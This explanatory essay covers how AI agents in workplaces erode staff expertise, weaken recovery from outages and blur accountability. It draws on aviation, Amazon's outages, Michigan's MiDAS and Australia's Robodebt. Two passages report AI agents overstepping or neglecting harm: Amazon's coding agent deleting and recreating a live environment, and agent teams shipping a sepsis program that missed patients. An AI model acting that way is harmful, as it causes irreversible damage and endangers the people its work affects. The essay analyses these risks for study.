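Evidence from companies' accounts is more encouraging. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, study organization capital, the durable, firm-specific knowledge that a company gains by doing its work and that makes it more efficient. They measure AI investment by how many people with AI skills a company employs, and use job descriptions to identify the jobs that build organization capital. AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. The gains came from AI jobs that build organization capital.

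*Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) reports that a company whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's from 2018 to 2024 had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker. Its total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, not only labor, grew by 7.5 points more. The paper also reports that 58% of AI jobs built organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* adds that the gains took several years to build up and were especially strong at firms that started with little organization capital.

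This is the best evidence so far that AI can add to what a company knows, and it fits the J-curve. The results are still associations. According to Long, earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and industry shocks do not explain them, but better-managed companies may both hire AI specialists and document their own practices. A job description also shows what a company wants someone to build, which may differ from what it still has five years later.

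The two papers can both be right, because Babina and colleagues count the specialists who turn a company's knowledge into systems, while Acemoglu and colleagues model the people who use those systems and stop learning. An insurer could employ three engineers to write its claims knowledge into an agent and gain productivity for six years, but end up with fewer handlers who could tell whether that knowledge was still correct. Most of the period that Babina and colleagues studied also came before companies could buy a capable agent without hiring anyone to build it.

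### Can the agent hold the knowledge?

Perhaps losing human knowledge does not matter if the agent remembers everything. A stored record remains available when experts retire or forget, and a new handler can search it on the first day. Sharing experts' knowledge through AI has already worked in customer service, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and less skilled workers by 34%, while the most experienced gained very little. They attribute this to the assistant passing on the best workers' tacit knowledge, according to Brookings. Today's agents could go further, for example by reading ten years of claim files or interviewing a handler before retirement.

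A record keeps only what someone put into it. Suppose the agent refuses a roofing claim and stores the photographs, the policy clause, and the reason "quote is 60% above the regional average". This is more than many handlers would write. But the experienced handler knew to photograph the north side of the roof, because the roofing firm had once billed for damage that was not there. If nobody wrote that down, the agent can't retrieve it. Records of decisions also tend to leave out rejected options, which a successor often needs when conditions change. An agent's written reason may also sound plausible without matching how it reached the decision.

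Even perfectly stored records become outdated. In the model of knowledge collapse, Σ² lowers the value of everything the community knows, whether a person or a system stores it. Someone has to notice when a price table or a legal exception no longer applies. Some software companies never revised most of their agents' configuration files, which suggests that this upkeep does not happen by itself.

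Checking the record takes skills that the organization may have lost by relying on the agent. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants used an earlier AI model on a task it could not solve. Their performance fell by about 19 percentage points because they followed confident wrong answers that they lacked the expertise to reject. Current models would make fewer such errors, so people would also get less practice at catching them. An agent can check another agent's records for contradictions and missing documents, but if both learned from the same files, they may share a mistake that someone can find only by comparing the record with the roof itself.

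How a company organizes an agent's memory may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that learn from what people believe and feed a summary back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data always improved learning, but replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one thing. A system that updated too quickly could not reliably improve learning. These results give the insurer a reason to keep separate memories for roofs and floods, and perhaps to have the agent treat a decision as a precedent only after it has survived appeal.

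An agent's memory can replace much of what an office used to keep in people's heads, provided a few people remain who know enough to correct it. The office can collect evidence on how many such people it needs.

### What an office can measure

Most of these measures need no new technology, but the office should take the first readings before the agent arrives.

| What to measure | How the claims office could do it | Warning sign |
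|---|---|---|
| Practice | Count the claims of each type that each handler settles from start to finish without the agent | Nobody has settled a disputed flood claim in six months |
| Depth | List who can handle each difficult type of claim | One name, close to retirement |
| Succession | Compare the number of trainees who qualify with the number of experts who leave | More leave than qualify for two years running |
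| Reasons | Ask a handler to explain past decisions from the record alone | The share that the handler can explain is falling |
| Upkeep | Count the stored rules that a named person has confirmed or changed in the past year | Most rules have had no review |

The test of reasons is the only direct check on whether records preserve knowledge. The office should draw the records at random and choose a handler who did not work on them. With 50 records, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a sample that size can detect a large drop but not a slow decline. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 300 records.

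The amount of practice people get gives the earliest warning, because it changes on the day the agent starts. In the invented example, the number of claims that people settle falls from 100 to 20 in the first month, when the stock of knowledge has barely changed. The office can also use the model to decide how much work to leave to people. The stock levels off at q / (1 − λ), so at a λ of 0.95 the team needs 75 disputed claims a month to keep a stock of 1,500, and 50 to keep 1,000. The agent could then take 25 or 50 of the claims instead of 80, and the insurer would have to decide whether the extra knowledge is worth the slower service. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the assumed λ, which the office can correct once it has tested its handlers without the agent.

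## How processes lose or keep the ability to recover from failure

An office may not notice for years that it has lost knowledge, because it needs that knowledge mainly when the agent stops working. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained four decades ago why automation tends to leave people badly prepared for its failure.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers often saw the human operator as unreliable, so they automated every task they could specify. The operator kept the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, and also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

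Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has usually gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice than before. Bainbridge notes that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they learn this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant could rely on what they had learned by running it manually, but their successors didn't have that experience.

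An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the claims office, a handler who takes over a half-finished flood claim likewise has to find out what the agent has already checked, paid and promised.

Monitoring an automated system does not keep operators ready to take over. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator has little basis for judging whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment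 in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Written procedures are not enough because they cannot cover every fault. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system can just shut itself down.

Bainbridge wrote about work in which an operator may have only seconds or minutes to act. A claims handler usually has hours and can ask a colleague, so an office can tolerate a slower takeover. But the handler needs practice just as much as the operator does.

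### Airline pilots without their automation

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The false speed readings lasted only about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and one copilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators reported in 2012 that the copilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They also identified other causes, including poor coordination between the pilots, so the crash does not show how much skill pilots in general had lost.

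In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings at an airport unfamiliar to most of them, while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. A copilot carried out their instructions but offered no advice.

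The pilots' physical flying skills had held up fairly well. With both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off, they strayed too far from the assigned speed in 15% of cases during the arrival, compared with 8% on autopilot. This difference could be due to chance. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying without either aid.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. None of them ever practiced navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

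The researchers also turned off the warnings for instrument failures and then made instruments fail. In one test they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, much as ice had done on Flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots solved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, and the other half had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

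An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were off the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though with only 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. Their study cannot confirm this, because they did not test the same pilots before they had spent years flying with automation, and some people may be both more distractible and worse at navigating.

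In early 2013, before the study appeared, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed. Later that year, partly in response to another crash in 2009, the FAA issued a rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. The study's results suggest that the rule targeted pilots' weaknesses better than the request did, since manual flying was the skill they had retained best. The equivalent for a claims office would be to have handlers practice working out why a claim looks odd, as well as filling in the payment form.

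### What makes a process recoverable

Skilled people help a process recover from failure, and so do spare capacity, independent suppliers, reversible steps, and ways to detect trouble early. An agent can weaken or strengthen each of these.

| What recovery needs | How an agent can weaken it | How an agent can strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | The office cuts staff or takes on more work until it needs the agent every day | The agent handles the surge after a storm, leaving people free for urgent claims |
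| People able to take over | Handlers stop practicing and do not know the state of open claims | The agent keeps a handover note on every open claim and sets practice cases |
| Independent suppliers | The agent, its backup and the tool that checks it all depend on one company | The office can switch to another supplier's model in minutes, while hiring staff takes months |
| Reversible steps | The agent pays, deletes or sends things before anyone can stop it | The agent saves the earlier version of each record and can correct thousands of entries overnight |
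| Early detection | The agent works around a fault, or repeats a plausible error in every file | The agent compares each decision with similar ones and reports an unusual pattern the same day |

Having two suppliers helps only if they fail at different times. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both will be down for at least 44 hours a year. A buyer may not find out about a shared provider without asking.

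Failures are harder to detect when an agent works around them. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Suppose the claims agent loses its connection to the price database. If it starts estimating prices, the number of closed claims stays the same and nobody investigates. If it stops and reports the fault, fewer claims are closed that day, but the office can fix the connection.

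The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more decisions there also are to reverse. An agent that decides 300 claims a day and gets 5% wrong because of a new fault will make 15 bad decisions if someone notices the fault within a day, and 300 if it takes 20 working days. The office can reopen a refused claim, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong person.

### Why averages miss the risk

An invented example shows why an office can lose most of its process resilience without any sign of trouble in its monthly report. The office used to complete 100 claims a day without an agent. With the agent, it completes 130. After two years, however, it has fewer handlers and they are out of practice, so on a day without the agent they can complete only 20. If the agent is down for a share p of working days, the office's average output is

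average = 130 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 130 − 110p

This drops below the old level of 100 only if p is more than 30/110, or about 27%. In a year of 250 working days, the agent would have to be down for more than 68 of them. No company would keep such an unreliable agent, so the average will show an improvement for any agent the office is likely to keep.

The more fragile of two offices can even have the better average. Suppose a second office has its handlers settle some claims by hand every week. It completes only 125 claims a day with the agent, but can still complete 80 without it.

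| Days per year without the agent | Average, first office | Average, second office | Worst day, first office | Worst day, second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 125 | 130 | 125 |
| 5 | 127.8 | 124.1 | 20 | 80 |
| 25 | 119 | 120.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 68 | 100 | 113 | 20 | 80 |

The first office has the higher average unless the agent is down for more than 19 days a year. A manager who compared the averages would probably tell the second office to stop practicing.

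Output on the worst day shows the difference, however rare that day is. An average multiplies the loss from an outage by the small share of days with outages. That makes sense if good days can make up for bad ones, as they may for a team that drafts marketing letters. It makes less sense for a claims office, because a family waiting on a burst-pipe claim during an outage gains nothing from the 30 extra claims the office closed each day in March.

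Recovery time is also informative. If both offices receive 110 new claims a day and the agent is down for ten days, the first office has a backlog of 900 claims and the second has 300. Once the agent returns, the first office can clear 20 backlogged claims a day on top of its new work and needs 45 working days to catch up, while the second can clear 15 a day and needs 20 working days. If the first office had used the agent to take on 130 new claims a day, it would have no spare capacity and would never catch up.

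However, a pilot can measure performance on the worst day only if an outage occurs during it. If the agent has a 1 in 250 chance of being down on any given day, 79% of 60-day pilots will end without an outage. The first office would then record 130 as its worst day. It can find out the real figure before an outage only by switching the agent off on purpose.

How much fallback capacity an office needs depends on its work. If only 15 of the 100 daily claims are urgent and the handlers know which ones, completing 20 a day may be enough for a short outage. The insurer could reasonably decide to accept delays to the rest, but it would first have to know how many claims the handlers can complete during an outage.

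### AI use and unstable software releases

Software teams have more experience with failure and recovery than most offices because any new release can break something. DORA, a Google research group, surveys software professionals every year. TechTarget's *Google DORA* explains that the group distinguishes throughput, the speed and efficiency of delivery, from instability, which concerns the quality and reliability of releases.

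DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that teams using more AI had higher throughput, reversing the previous year's result, but also higher instability. In the underlying comparison, quoted by RedMonk (2025), two people have the same traits, environment and processes, and the one who uses more AI tends to report higher personal effectiveness and better organizational performance, but also more instability. This resembles the invented office, which does better on average but worse when something breaks.

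The survey is self-reported and cannot show that AI caused the instability, since teams under pressure to deliver quickly may both use more AI and release less reliable software. Its findings also fit imperfectly with those from the software company whose engineers doubled their pull requests, where the revert rate fell slightly, although that rate misses many kinds of failure. A team whose releases fail more often may still be resilient if it can undo each failed release in minutes.

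DORA has since published a report on the return on investment from AI in software development. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, the report shows that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. Both figures can be true of the same teams over the same period only if their pull requests fell by more than half. That is hard to reconcile with the higher output the post also mentions. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises only from 5% to 6%. The direction of the effect matches the survey's, but its size is unclear.

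Some companies have responded by making failures easier to detect and reverse. At Spotify, AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes merged each month. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, its monitoring of running software and its capacity to roll back faulty releases. Recovery capacity has to grow with output, because a rollback system that can handle ten faulty releases a day may not cope with twenty.

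### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, lost access to a tool for tracking their costs. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* put the interruption at 13 hours and reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had set up access controls wrongly. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

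Both accounts can be true. If the access controls were too loose, a person could have deleted the environment too, but an agent with the same access may carry out a drastic plan before anyone has time to question it. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits this reading. It had also been pushing employees to use Kiro, with a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That goal did not measure how safely they used it.

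In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. Amazon says that in that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems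 let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Even by Amazon's account, nobody had kept a record up to date, and nothing contained the error once the engineer acted on the outdated advice. An engineer who knew that part of the system well might have recognized that the advice was outdated. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and some Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. If they are right, those units had less spare capacity for recovery.

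These incidents cannot show whether AI tools have made Amazon less reliable overall, because large websites had outages long before coding agents existed and Amazon has not published how often AI-assisted changes cause incidents compared with other changes. They are mainly useful as examples of how such failures happen.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A supplier can also withdraw an agent's underlying model with almost no notice. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. The government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again about a week before access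 returned for everyone on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and never used Fable 5. Using difference-in-differences, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The former Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before the model's release and 5.0 during its suspension, so they do not seem to have slowed down, although Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

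The likely reason is that they had a good substitute. During the suspension, Opus 4.8 was named in about three-quarters of their pull requests that named a Claude model. When Fable 5 came back, they used it for only 27% of such pull requests, down from 82% in its first three days.

The study's main limit is that Fable 5 had been available for only those three days, from June 9 to June 12, so nobody had had time to lose skills, cut staff or redesign a process around it. The merge rate is also a lenient measure, since over 90% of pull requests were already being merged and the developers themselves did 95% of the merges that Hua checked. The suspension tested whether developers could switch to a slightly weaker model from the same supplier, not what they could do without any agent.

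Some customers may have changed suppliers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM models rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. But Z.ai released a new, cheaper model on June 16, so some of its growth would probably have happened anyway. The traffic figures also don't measure whether customers' work suffered.

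Nobody appears to have measured and published how the withdrawal affected companies that used Mythos 5, or the service their customers received. The companies could still measure this, because their records should show how many cases they completed on each of those 19 days and how long any backlog took to clear.

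## How responsibility for automated decisions becomes unclear

A company can restore its service after a failure without anyone taking responsibility for the harm. Assigning responsibility means identifying who made the decision, who could have stopped it, and who must explain it and repair the harm.

Before the claims office used an agent, one person could often answer for the whole decision. The handler who refused a roofing claim had looked at the photographs, could change the decision until the letter went out, and took the call when the policyholder complained. Suppose a manager now tells the agent to refuse any repair quote more than 50% above the regional average, and a handler approves a list of forty refusals. The manager could have changed the rule but never saw the claim. The handler, who did not choose the rule, could have stopped the refusal but may have approved it as quickly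 as software reviewers gave their silent approvals. The person who takes the policyholder's call may be unable to change either the rule or the refusal.

Task metrics can improve meanwhile, because a wrongly refused claim also counts as closed, and it stays closed if the policyholder gives up. Governments in Michigan and Australia ran automated systems with this problem for years. Their software was far simpler than an AI agent, but courts and a public inquiry have documented in unusual detail what people did.

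### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and punish benefit fraud. The contract to build it was worth more than $47 million. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

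A federal court described the process in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with people's benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent each person a multiple-choice questionnaire, by mail or through an online account. Online users had 10 days to reply and the others had 14.
3. If no reply came, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some answers led to the same finding, even when the person wrote that any false statement was unintentional.
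4. It sent notices that gave the person 30 days to appeal.
5. It then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value, and could seize tax refunds and wages.

The program could not judge whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. Many people never saw the questionnaire because they had little reason to check their online accounts after their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 of benefits because she had not replied. She admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails.

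Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Undark reports that more than 40,000 people were accused. The two figures are compatible because one person could have several cases. When the agency reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings, it judged 93% of them wrong. Among findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. Human review may have helped less than it could have because staff used the same decision rules as the software.

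The 93% figure covers only some of the 53,633 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of a further 14,454 cases. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of these reversals. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply week-by-week figures, so a reversal means that the evidence did not support fraud. Some of those people may still have received money they were not owed. Undark reports that the agency eventually reversed about two-thirds of its findings and repaid $21 million.

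Meanwhile, the agency's count of fraud cases looked excellent. Metro Times reports that cases rose immediately after the launch and reached nearly 27,000 by the following year. But the count would rise whether the system was catching more fraud or accusing more innocent people. The agency could have used its other records to tell which was happening. It knew how many findings rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, and the post office was returning some of its letters as undeliverable. In one month of 2014, people called its phone line more than 260,000 times during business hours, and about 90% of the calls went unanswered. Checking a random sample of just 20 automated findings would have been enough, since at an error rate of 93%, about 19 of them would have been wrong.

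### Who answered for MiDAS

The agency wrote the decision rules, one contractor turned them into software, and another, CSG Government Solutions, advised on policy and managed the project. CSG had recommended averaging earnings when no better information was available, and had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. It had also recommended that an examiner review each decision. The agency adopted the averaging but let the software issue findings with no examiner involved.

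The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes several people who had some influence over the system. Sharon Moffet-Massey became the agency's director six months after the launch, and her name appeared on the questionnaires and notices under "authorized by". She testified that she had not known of any problems apart from an occasional hiccup. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collections. When people called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

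Moffet-Massey had the power to stop the automated findings, and she used it in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Correcting individual cases took longer. The agency accused Carmelita Colvin of fraud in 2014. A sheriff's office later refused to hire her because of the charge and her debt to the state, and a judge did not dismiss her case until early 2020.

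In February 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit over the system, agreeing to review the automated findings and suspend collections based on them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as making the August 2015 changes permanent.

The courts have found it harder to hold individuals responsible. In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated anyone's rights, and claims against two contractors were still pending. That December, a later director of the agency acknowledged the 93% error rate in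 a letter and attributed it to "a technology system implemented under Gov. Rick Snyder" (Dale, 2023). By then, the agency was replacing that system for $78 million.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government made much the same error with a whole year's income. From 2015–16 to 2019, it used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, but tax records showed only annual totals. When the government had no better evidence, it spread the annual total evenly over 26 two-week periods.

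Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, this produces a false overpayment of A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because their earnings are not steady.

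The Robodebt scheme was attractive because it was supposed to save money. In the preface to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The commission concluded that the projected savings were not real. It also counted costs the projection had left out, including running the scheme, hiring experts to repair it, holding inquiries, settling a class action and canceling debts.

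Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, heard from distressed constituents and took the matter to ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016, according to his *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt* (Wilkie, 2023). Robodebt continued despite several official inquiries and numerous Administrative Appeals Tribunal rulings against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

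Those rulings could have exposed the harm sooner. An official's misreading of one person's payslip may affect only that person, but when a tribunal rejects the way an automated system calculates debts, every debt calculated that way is in doubt. A department that sorted its lost appeals by reason would have seen the same reason repeatedly.

In 2020, the government settled the class action and reduced to zero all debts it had based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologized. According to APRA (2024), Australia's prudential regulator, the central findings of the Commission's final report of July 2023 were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the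 Robodebt Scheme*). It made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

The Robodebt Royal Commission had trouble establishing who had decided what. It had so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefing papers. Outside bodies had not established this either, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Commission's report criticized both the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's.

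Automation explains only part of this. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis, and officials could have concealed that about a manual scheme too. But an employee who had to calculate each debt from payslips would probably have noticed when someone had been out of work for half the year.

### The moral crumple zone

An employee who is closely involved in an automated decision may get too much of the blame when the system fails, despite having limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this employee to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the employee absorbs the blame and the system keeps its good reputation.

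One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

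Formal rules can have the same effect. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly just after well-publicized accidents, and where an operator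 seems to have been able to intervene. The argument rests on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which is too little evidence to tell how often the wrong person is blamed.

The claims office could create a crumple zone just by adding a human approval step. A handler who receives 60 proposed refusals an hour and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly can check only four of them, but is the named approver of all 60. The insurer could then discipline the handler for a wrong refusal. To make the handler truly responsible, the insurer would have to provide enough time to check each case and the authority to overrule the agent.

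### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

An organization may also use several agents that check or build on each other's work. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others present could act instead, which they call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in AI agents.

In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents knew that treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them and nobody else would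 cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, all using the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models but only 1 and 5 points with the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a more capable model did not always make teams worse.

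Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Many agents finished their own part and left problems elsewhere alone, which is a reasonable way to follow instructions but means that no agent looks after the whole program. The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that advantage remains after accounting for the three behaviors.

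| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the document, which described what a safe program had to do. It helped in a different way from the lead, apparently by making the agents more cautious in their own parts. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable approach in both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and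 the benefit of the group chat was too uncertain to rely on.

These results come only from Anthropic's models and from tasks that forced a choice between two goals. The three behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task, and consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. The table's analysis cannot prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments.

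The findings suggest that an insurer should give one agent responsibility for the final result instead of adding more reviewers. That agent could catch more wrongful refusals, but it cannot bear the consequences of one, so a person would still have to answer for the whole team's work.

### When automated decisions are easier to audit

Automation can also make responsibility clearer. A human examiner may be unable to explain two years later why one applicant seemed dishonest and another did not. Software can record every step of every decision, and a reviewer can search those records for patterns.

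The MiDAS case supports this argument because the system's log was better evidence than the agency's own account. An agency witness testified that a human examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs. But in the log, the decisive steps were marked "batch", the system's label for automatic processing, and had taken place seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

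A shared rule also makes errors easier to correct in bulk. Australia could cancel every debt that relied on averaging because the same method had produced them all. If hundreds of officials had each misjudged people's incomes differently, someone would have had to reopen the files one by one.

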